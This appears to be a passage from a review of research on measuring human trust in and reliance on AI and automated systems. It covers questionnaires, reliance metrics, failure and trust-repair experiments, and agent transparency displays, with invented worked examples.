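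McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, analysed people's answers about AI systems and found that the statements fell almost exactly into two groups, negative and positive. Two earlier analyses had found much the same. Trust and distrust may be separate attitudes, or people may just respond differently to negative wording. Researchers can't tell which from this scale, because all its distrust statements are worded negatively and all its trust statements positively.

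McGrath and colleagues also tested whether trust scores change with a system's quality. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car. The first study varied how well the system performed, and the second varied its integrity. In every comparison, people who read the better description gave trust scores at least 1.5 standard deviations higher, a very large difference. In the first study, a statistical model that included these scores explained over 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to follow the system. But participants had only read about the system, and intentions stated on the same form a minute later are weak evidence of what people would do when using it. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version, which researchers can use repeatedly during a task with little interruption.

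Newer questionnaires measure the reasons for trust separately. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes two of them. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) gives one score for how well users think they understand the system and another for how well they think it performs. If a tutorial teaches a driver about her car's limits, the first score may rise while the second falls, and a single average could hide both changes. The Trust in AI Scale covers ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance as parts of overall trust. Moritz Körber's questionnaire, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), has 19 statements, including some about the maker ("The developers are trustworthy") or the user's experience ("I already know similar systems").

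People may not make the distinctions that researchers do. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, but had difficulty telling the three apart. This is understandable, because a lay person looking at a single prediction has little reason to think it accurate but untrustworthy.

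### Watching what people do

Behavioural measures avoid the problems of wording. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users changed their first answer after seeing its advice. Other researchers record how often people delegate a task to the system or check its work, but all four measures can change when trust does not.

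Agreement between a user and a system rises when the user gets better at the task, even if she knows nothing about the system. Suppose the system is right on 80 per cent of yes/no questions and the user on 60 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 56 per cent of the questions. If she studies until she is right on 90 per cent, they will agree on 74 per cent.

Counting only the times users switch to the system's answer excludes cases where they already agreed with it, but switching also depends on how sure users are of their own answers. They will switch more often if the questions get harder or they get tired, even if their opinion of the system stays the same. The stakes matter too. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people follow wrong advice less readily when they have more to gain from the right answer, for example when the task involves an email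 to their boss rather than the mood of a tweet.

Delegation depends heavily on workload. An operator dealing with two alarms may let the system run a pump that she would have run herself on a quiet day. Researchers usually take less checking as a sign of more trust, but people also check less when they have a deadline or when checking becomes harder. If a new button makes it easy to open the source of a claim, users may check more even if they trust the system no less.

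Checking is also hard to observe outside the laboratory. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbots in real conversations, notes that the records show what people say next but little about what they believe or later decide. A user who looks up a claim elsewhere without mentioning it leaves the same record as one who accepts it without checking.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

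Even an accurate count of how often a user agrees with the system or switches to its answer would not show whether she was right to follow it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes two rates. The user first answers alone, then sees the advice and may change her answer. The researcher excludes cases where her first answer matches the advice, because they don't show whether she relied on the system or herself.

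- *Relative AI reliance* is how often users switch to correct advice, as a share of the cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often users hold out against wrong advice, as a share of the cases where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

To take an invented example, suppose a user answers 100 yes/no questions. The system is right on 80 and her first answer on 60, independently. She is therefore wrong when the system is right on 32 questions (80 per cent of the 40 she gets wrong), and right when it is wrong on 12 (20 per cent of the 60 she gets right). On the remaining 56 they agree, 48 times correctly, and she keeps her answer. She does this once without explanations and once with them:

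| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 24 of 32 (75%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Holds out against wrong advice | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Final answers that match the system's | 85 | 93 |
| Final answers that are correct | 79 | 79 |

With explanations, the user gained four correct answers by accepting more good advice and lost four by following more bad advice. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that explanations had increased trust, while one who measured only accuracy would conclude that they had no effect. Schemmer and colleagues think there is an ethical difference between ignoring good advice and following bad advice. A doctor who ignores a correct warning makes the same mistake she would have made alone, but a doctor who drops a correct cancer diagnosis because of the system would have done better without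 it.

An experiment measured these rates in 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw the AI's advice alone, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. With highlights, people switched to correct advice 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 29.6 per cent without them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They held out against wrong advice 69.5 per cent of the time with highlights, compared with 71.9 per cent without them. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest real decline.

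*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports another experiment in which the rates moved in opposite directions, as in the invented example. People who saw example-based explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. That decline could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 25 per cent.

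A single score for appropriate reliance combines cases where the advice is right with cases where it is wrong. If a system is usually right, this score can improve simply because people follow its advice more often, even if they are no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, which is not a reliable difference.

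Experiments that make people answer before seeing the system's answer may reduce the overreliance that researchers want to measure, because answering first is a form of cognitive forcing. In most products, people see the system's answer first, so they may accept wrong advice more often than these experiments suggest. The method also doesn't work when people have no first answer to give, such as when they ask an AI agent to plan a trip from scratch.

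### Relying too much or judging badly

With explanations, the user in the example gives in to wrong advice nine times and rejects correct advice four times, which suggests that she relies on the system too much. But she scores 79, and would have scored 80 by always following its advice, which suggests that she relies on it too little. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that this contradiction arises in real experiments, and they resolve it by asking what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information.

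They define the reliance level as the probability that the user takes the system's answer when it differs from her own. In the example, she does so in 29 of 44 disagreements (66 per cent) without explanations and 37 of 44 (84 per cent) with them. They then calculate two scores for comparison. The baseline is the score a rational person would get by always following either her own answers or the system's, whichever are better on average. In the example, it is 80. The benchmark is the score she would get by choosing case by case, using all the information available in each case.

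Suppose the questions contain enough clues to identify every one of the system's errors. A rational person would then follow the system in 32 of the 44 disagreements (73 per cent) and score 92. By this standard, our user relies on it slightly too little without explanations and too much with them. Either way she falls 13 marks short, and Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts:

- *Reliance loss* comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Without explanations, the user takes 29 suggestions. A rational person limited to 29 would take only good ones and score 89, so the reliance loss is 3 marks. With explanations, a rational person who had to take 37 would score 87, so the loss is 5.
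- *Discrimination loss* comes from following the system on the wrong questions. It is the rest of the shortfall, 10 marks without explanations and 8 with them.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12 marks, to compare experiments.

The user's judgement helped her less with explanations than without them. Her discrimination loss was smaller with explanations, but someone who accepts nearly every suggestion has fewer chances to choose badly. Without explanations, she accepted 29 suggestions and got 31 of the 44 disputed questions right, about six more than the 25 or so expected if she had picked 29 at random. With explanations, she accepted 37 and again got 31 right, only about two more than the 29 or so expected by chance.

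The right level of reliance also depends on whether the questions contain clues about when the system is wrong. Without such clues, a rational person would follow the system every time, and both of our user's reliance levels would be too low.

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this worsened their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so trusting it less on every question would have helped very little. The benchmark was set high because it assumed that each question was enough to tell whether the person or the AI would be right,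 but the conclusion held under a more cautious estimate.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by combining their own answers with the AI's. An experiment like this is a poor test of whether people can tell good advice from bad.

### How closely stated trust matches behaviour

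People's reported trust predicts their behaviour only weakly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who reported more trust in the AI were more likely to follow its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so reported trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how much people followed the advice.

Even this may overstate the connection. The correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions, at -0.35 in two and a statistically insignificant -0.17 in the third. This can happen if people both trusted the AI more and followed it more in some conditions than in others, while the more trusting people within each condition followed it slightly less. The overall figure would then reflect differences between the conditions and would not reliably predict what any one person will do.

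Behaviour can also change while stated trust stays about the same, so a questionnaire alone might not detect the change. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often than those who didn't, but their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for the others.

The mismatch comes partly from timing and scope. A rating at the end of an experiment covers the whole system, whereas each decision concerns one piece of advice. People's general tendency to trust is even less specific to the decision, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found it did not predict reliance on AI. The paper proposes a closer comparison, between the trust a user reports after one problem and whether she accepts the AI's answer when they disagree on the next.

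Better timing would not remove the mismatch entirely. One participant in the fact-checking experiment wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the evidence supported the AI's claims, that person could agree with it as often as someone who trusted it from the start.

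## Experiments on capability, failure and intention

Researchers can test whether trust changes with performance by making a system fail and watching what its users do. John Lee and Neville Moray did this in 1992 with the simulated pasteurisation plant mentioned earlier. Participants ran the plant over repeated trials, choosing between automatic and manual control and rating their trust, while the researchers introduced faults.

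### Faults in a simulated plant

When a fault persisted across trials, operators' trust fell gradually, reaching its lowest point only after six trials. It then began to recover, even though the fault was still there. Lee and See think operators learned to understand such faults and work around them. Trust did not fully recover when the automation became reliable again, possibly because operators who had switched to manual control could not see the controller working properly.

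*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments that linked trust with behaviour. A statistical model that combined operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in their use of the three automatic controllers. The link was much weaker in the fact-checking experiment described above, but the results aren't directly comparable, because Lee's model included more than trust and used data from the same people over many trials.

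Muir and Moray reported two similar experiments in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. This may be reasonable, since a harmless fault can be a sign that a harmful one will follow. Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also trusted its other function less, which makes sense if the same cause could make both fail.

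According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error. If a pump always delivers five litres too many, the operator can ask for five fewer, but she can't compensate for an error that changes every time. People will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of SWORD, a military robot that was in Iraq and fully operational in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

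Muir and Moray found that faith in the automation best predicted operators' trust early on. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, dependability was the best predictor of undergraduates' trust throughout. Unlike Muir and Moray's participants, the undergraduates also used automatic control more than manual control. The order in which trust develops may therefore depend on who the operators are and what they expect of machines. Neither result challenges the basic finding that operators' trust depends on how well the automation works.

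### Pooled results

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to estimate how strongly different factors are related to trust in robots. They found 29 studies, of which 10 reported usable correlations and 11 reported usable experimental comparisons. They grouped the factors into those concerning the robot, the user and the setting.

| Kind of factor | Average correlation with trust |
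|---|---|
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 |
| Robot, performance only (such as reliability and false alarms) | 0.34 |
| User (abilities and personal characteristics) | 0.09 |
| Setting (team and task) | 0.11 |

Of the correlations with trust in the table, the one for performance is the largest, at 0.34, but it accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation. The estimates for user and setting were so uncertain that the true correlations could be zero or considerably larger than the averages. In the experimental studies, changing a factor shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

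These averages also depend on what researchers chose to vary. If they compare a robot that nearly always works with one that fails half the time, but recruit only students of similar age and background, the robot will seem to affect trust far more than the user does.

Later analyses found more factors that matter for trust. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update of the analysis by Hancock and colleagues, confirmed the three categories and identified significant influences within each. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues found that characteristics of the user, the AI and the context all predicted trust in AI, including the AI's reliability and human likeness. Some of these factors were unrelated to how well the AI performed.

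Kaplan and colleagues suggest that designers could use these findings to raise or lower trust as needed. Making a system more reliable also makes it better for users, but making it more humanlike may raise their trust without improving the system. *From Tools to Agents*, a newer and larger analysis, pools 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people. However, it concerns acceptance of AI, and people may accept a system they do not trust.

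### A numerical model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use two running totals to describe how trust changes, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones. Trust is a/(a + b), so it lies between 0 and 1. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*, and the starting values represent what the user believed before seeing the system work.

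Suppose a user starts with a = b = 2, and that a success adds 1 to *a* while a failure adds 3 to *b*:

| | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

A single failure thus costs the user as much trust as she regains from 18 successes.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 participants who completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable at flagging possible threats in photographs, and participants rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. Participants also tended to start with a favourable view of the drones, unlike the neutral user in the example.

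To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each participant's trust from the drones' performance record, the other participants' data, and that participant's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's older time-series model, adapted to use the same performance record, had an average error of 0.101. Some participants did not fit the new model. Four almost always reported very low trust, and others' trust rose and fell in ways that the drones' performance did not explain.

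Failures would affect a trusting user more than successes even if she gave them no extra weight. Suppose a failure added only 1 to *b*. After ten successes, another success would raise her trust from 0.86 to 0.87, while a failure would lower it to 0.80, and it would take six more successes to return to 0.86. The failure has the larger effect because she already expected the system to work. A sharp drop in trust after a failure therefore does not by itself show that people overreact to failures.

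If people give failures extra weight, their trust may stay low however much experience they have. Guo and Yang show that, in their model, trust settles at a fixed level when a system's reliability is constant. With the weights in the example, it settles at 0.75 for a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This would be undertrust if trust were only an estimate of the chance of success. But a failure often does more harm than a success does good, and a user who takes that into account may be right to give failures more weight.

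### When the failure happens

In this model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. A user who sees one failure and then ten successes ends at 0.71, and so does a user who sees ten successes and then one failure. But average trust over the 11 trials is 0.55 for the user who sees the failure first and 0.76 for the one who sees it last, a difference that a questionnaire given only at the end would not detect.

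In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Munjal Desai and colleagues asked participants to guide a robot along a course. Participants could drive the robot themselves or let it drive. The researchers made it less reliable at different points in the run and asked about trust both during the run and afterwards. Early drops in reliability reduced trust during the run, but the questionnaire at the end did not show this loss. Trust also took time to adjust to changes in the robot's performance.

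Early failures can also have lasting effects, which the model does not predict. Lee and See describe work by Jean Fox and Deborah Boehm-Davis in which people trusted and used automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. One explanation is that people who distrust a system stop using it and so miss its later successes, as in the feedback described earlier. In the model, users see every result, as Guo and Yang's participants did.

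Early successes carry the opposite risk. A user who has seen a long run of good results may check less often and miss the occasional fault, so her trust can keep growing. A lack of evidence can therefore sustain overtrust as well as undertrust.

### Why people abandon algorithms that err

A user who loses trust in a system has to rely on something else, which may be worse. In the five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do. They chose whether to tie their earnings to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, either their own or another person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

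People who watch a forecasting model at work usually see it make mistakes, since even good forecasts are often wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes. Participants also thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They may have been right, since a fixed statistical formula doesn't improve, but a much less accurate human forecaster is still a poor choice today, even if he might improve.

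Guo and Yang's formula shows how a double standard can lead to the wrong choice, even after long experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a statistical model is right 80 per cent of the time and a human 70 per cent. If an observer counts the model's failures three times as heavily as its successes, her trust in it will settle at 0.57. If she counts the human's failures and successes equally, her trust in him will settle at 0.70. She will therefore prefer the human, who is the worse forecaster, however many forecasts she sees.

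Overconfidence can also make people rely less on automation. Lee and See describe an experiment by Yili Liu, Robert Fuld and Christopher Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though it copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Lee and See also describe an experiment in which errors by a car's navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way. This could be sensible, since those drivers had a better alternative, unlike the participants in the forecasting studies who bet against a better model.

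Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who expected automation to be perfect sometimes stopped using it once they discovered that it wasn't. Advertising a system as flawless may therefore increase users' trust at first but make them lose more of it after the first mistake.

### Apologies, denials and promises

Makers sometimes have a system say something after a failure to repair trust, an idea that comes from research on people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues found that apologies repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while denials worked better when the accusation concerned integrity. An apology for incompetence suggests that the person will try to improve, but an apology for dishonesty confirms that he was dishonest.

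Denial seems to work less well for robots. In *"I Don't Believe You"*, Sarah Sebo and colleagues (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise to them. The robot framed the breach as a matter of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied it. Players were most likely to retaliate when it framed the breach as a matter of integrity and denied it. They had just experienced the broken promise, which may be why they did not accept the denial.

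The timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust can also affect whether it works. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner (2015) tested apologies, promises and additional reasons to trust the robot. The robot guided 319 people through a virtual office, made a mistake, and later offered to guide them out in an emergency. All three kinds of message could repair trust if the robot gave them when it asked people to follow it again, but not if it gave them straight after the mistake. People may have forgotten the earlier message by the emergency, or may not have connected it with the later choice of whether to follow the robot.

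Apologies and other attempts to repair trust do not work indefinitely. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had participants work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored participants' belief that the robot was trustworthy, and denials were the least effective.

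It is probably good that trust repair has limits. If nobody has changed a robot's software, users learn nothing new about its navigation from an apology, so any trust the apology restores is unwarranted. A promise to do better is useful only if someone has fixed the fault. The most useful repair would be evidence of the fix, such as a record of how the new version handled the situation where the old one failed.

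Even an honest account of a system's faults can make people trust it too much. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which university students looked at photographs of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why an aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid was not reliable enough to justify it.

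The problem is probably that users can learn why an aid makes errors without learning how often it makes them. A student who learns why the aid sometimes reports a soldier where there is none may feel that she understands it, but she still doesn't know whether it is wrong one time in a hundred or one time in three. The explanation would help her more if it also let her recognise the photographs that the aid tends to get wrong.

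### Following a robot that has just failed

In some experiments, people ignored a system's failures. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and did this badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was waiting to direct them to an exit, although they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier.

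In smaller follow-up studies, the researchers tested more obvious failures by the robot. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants did not leave the way they had come in.

In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes. The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. It also had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, so participants may have assumed that it was better at evacuations than at finding meeting rooms. In Lee and See's terms, information about its purpose may have outweighed information about its performance. Participants may also have trusted the university not to put them in danger, in which case their following the robot is weak evidence that they trusted the robot itself.

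The sample was also small. Only 13 people saw the robot perform badly before following it in the main experiment. Even if about a fifth of people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that 13 in a row would follow it. The experiment shows that a recent failure does not reliably stop people from following a system, but it does not show that nearly everyone would follow a failed robot in a real fire.

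People also overlook failures when they are busy with something else. Lee and See describe experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which participants who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures. In a separate study where monitoring was the only task, people detected almost all failures. Parasuraman and his colleagues repeated their experiment with experienced pilots, and then with rarer faults, and found the same pattern.

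Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it, which suggests that trust contributes to missed failures, but workload alone could also explain them. Moray argued that missing an occasional failure may even be the best a person can do, because watching a machine that rarely fails takes time from other work. A driver who watched her car's controls constantly would gain little from having it steer. In a flight simulation, having participants take over the monitoring task for ten minutes helped them later detect far more of the automation's failures.

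### Ability and intention

All these experiments concern whether a system can do its job. A user who wants a system to be safe as well as helpful must also consider what it is trying to do. A capable self-driving car might still take risks that its passenger would refuse. Helpfulness and safety match only roughly the ability and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues distinguish in people, because an incompetent system can cause harm without any bad intention.

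*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) separated capability from intention in an online game with 400 participants. Half believed they were playing with a robot and half with another person, but software made the decisions in both cases. Participants chose whether to let a simulated drone decide where to search for targets or to give up points to control it themselves. Often one location offered more targets but worse weather. The capable drones succeeded every time in clear weather and 66 per cent of the time in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Some drones of each kind preferred risky locations and others preferred safe ones.

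"Intention" in this experiment therefore means willingness to take risks, not goodwill. Participants could tell it apart from capability. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated capability at 0.52 on average for the capable drones and 0.29 for the less capable ones, and risk-taking at 0.66 for the bold drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones.

Participants also carried their beliefs about capability and risk-taking over to new tasks separately. Their ratings of capability changed less when they moved on to a mapping task, which required the same skill in bad weather, than when they moved on to firefighting. Firefighting required a new skill but again involved choosing between risky and safe options, and ratings of risk-taking changed less after this move than after the move to mapping. The differences were small, but they suggest that people do more than carry one overall level of trust from task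 to task.

People's stated trust in the robot was related to both its perceived capability and its perceived risk-taking, but more than twice as strongly to capability. Whether they handed over control, however, depended on how the robot's perceived risk-taking compared with their own. Participants who preferred the safe location delegated less to a robot they considered bold, while those who preferred the risky one delegated more. Stated trust alone predicted these decisions less well than a combination of trust, perceived capability and perceived risk-taking, so a single question about trust would miss part of what people consider before handing over control.

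Participants who believed they were playing with a person reported more trust and thought their partner's choices were more like their own, but they did not delegate significantly more often. The only stakes were points and a chance of a $10 bonus, so the experiment cannot show how people would weigh a robot's risk-taking if their own safety depended on it.

Shared values are closer to what people usually mean by good intentions. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, 2024) includes an experiment in which 89 people worked with five artificial agents in a fictional hostage rescue. The researchers designed the agents' values to vary in how similar they were to each participant's. Participants trusted an agent more when they considered its values similar to their own.

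However, the attempt to control similarity failed, because participants did not perceive the agents' values as the researchers had intended. The experiment shows that perceived similarity and trust are correlated, but not which causes the other. Someone who thinks an agent gives good advice may assume that it shares her values. To separate the effect of values from that of advice quality, researchers would need agents that give equally good advice but pursue different aims, and participants who notice the difference.

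## Experiments on showing what a system is doing

In most of the experiments above, people had to infer a system's abilities and aims from its results. Designers can also show them while the system is working, for example by displaying its current goal, its reasons and the outcome it predicts. If the argument for transparency is right, people who see such a display should intervene when the system is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone.

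### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives what is around her, then understands what it means, and then predicts what will happen next. Chen and colleagues ask what an operator needs to see in order to follow an agent in the same way:

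- *Level 1* is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- *Level 2* is why: its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
- *Level 3* is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose an operator has to send one of several drones to search a harbour. A level 1 screen could show the proposed route as a dashed line on a map, which becomes solid once she approves the route. At level 2, a larger icon could mean that a drone would arrive sooner, and a faint icon that its equipment doesn't suit the task. The operator would then see why the agent didn't choose the nearest drone, whose icon is large but faint. A level 3 screen could draw a margin around the predicted path that widens where the route is less certain.

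Chen and colleagues collected these designs from other researchers as suggestions for how to apply the model. They don't think every screen needs all three levels, because an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust, since someone who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

Level 3 is the hardest to design because people misread probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, although it cuts the risk of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics instead of single numbers, but say the evidence is mixed. In one air traffic control study they describe, showing uncertainty with colours and symbols worked better than showing a single probability, but adding the predicted flight path did not significantly improve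 accuracy.

### Operators directing unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested displays based on this model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants used a computer to direct several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight.

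At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. At the next level, text and a wheel-shaped chart also showed how factors such as speed and coverage had affected the recommendation. The highest level also showed uncertainty by fading parts of the chart and including statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives participants' rates of correct acceptance and rejection. The plan-only rates below come from subtracting the gains it reports, and the last two rows combine its figures with the agent's error rate.

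| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first choice when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Accepted it overall | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Picked the right plan overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Participants accepted the agent's first choice about equally often at all three levels, but became much better at telling when to accept it as the agent showed them more. When they saw only the plan, they were right only slightly more often than the 62.5 per cent of missions they would have got right by always accepting the first choice. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped them with both good and bad plans. Seeing its uncertainty helped mainly with bad ones, and its effect on correct acceptance was too small to distinguish from chance.

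The agent's mistakes came from outside information, such as a commander's wishes or an intelligence report. Participants received messages about this information, so they could check the agent's reasoning against it. For instance, if the agent had chosen a vehicle for its speed, a participant who knew that the commander cared more about coverage had a reason to reject the plan. The displays were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Because three in every eight plans were wrong, participants also had good reason to read the display carefully, whereas an operator whose agent errs once in a thousand missions may stop reading it.

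Participants reported more trust in the agent's recommendations at the highest level than at the lowest, although the agent was wrong just as often. They may have overtrusted it, or they may have correctly judged that it was more useful when it reported its uncertainty. Their trust in how the agent analysed information did not change significantly.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. Bhaskara compared five studies and found that they added different information at similar levels of transparency, so one study's "high" level might include uncertainty while another's included predicted outcomes. In an experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Displaying predicted outcomes along with the robot's reasoning improved participants' understanding of the robot and increased their trust. When the display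 also showed uncertainty, neither understanding nor trust differed significantly from that at the other levels. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people, but finding no significant difference is weak evidence of harm.

### What the extra information costs

Chen and colleagues warned that a fuller display should increase an operator's workload because it gives her more to read. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in participants' workload ratings or decision times. Selkowitz's participants didn't report more workload with fuller displays either. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise concluded that transparency need not increase workload. But these papers share many authors and methods, so their findings are not fully independent.

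There are exceptions. Mercado and colleagues note that earlier research had found greater workload and slower responses. Bhaskara describes two route-planning experiments by Julia Wright and colleagues. In one, participants guided soldiers and a robot between checkpoints, and they spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasoning. The reasoning also helped them use less fuel. When the display added predictions, fuel use rose again, but time at each checkpoint did not increase further.

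Ratings of workload may also understate the effort needed to use a display, because people can keep their workload down by ignoring it. The display's design probably matters as much as the amount of information it shows. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about trust and risk, and criticise it for having too many combinations to remember. They also describe a study by Ericka Rovira and colleagues in which a decision aid coloured each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among people who used the aid without them. Extra information can therefore help busy people if they can take it in quickly.

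### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

Operators of unmanned vehicles can often check an agent's plan against other information, but a soldier waiting outside a building may have only her robot's report of what is inside. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied this situation in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, using an online simulation in which a robot scouted buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals. After each scan, participants decided whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent them back to the start, but putting the gear on and removing it took time.

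One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also received its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a report of what its sensors had detected. Software generated these statements automatically from the robot's model of the world. The analysis included 140 people, each of whom worked with one version of the robot for three missions. These are the averages for those who had the faulty robot:

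| | Verdict only | Verdict and confidence | Verdict and sensor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Made the correct decision | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Completed the mission | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

The robot was wrong about 17 per cent of the time. People who received only its verdict knew it made mistakes but couldn't tell when, so they also rejected many correct assessments and did worse than if they had followed it every time.

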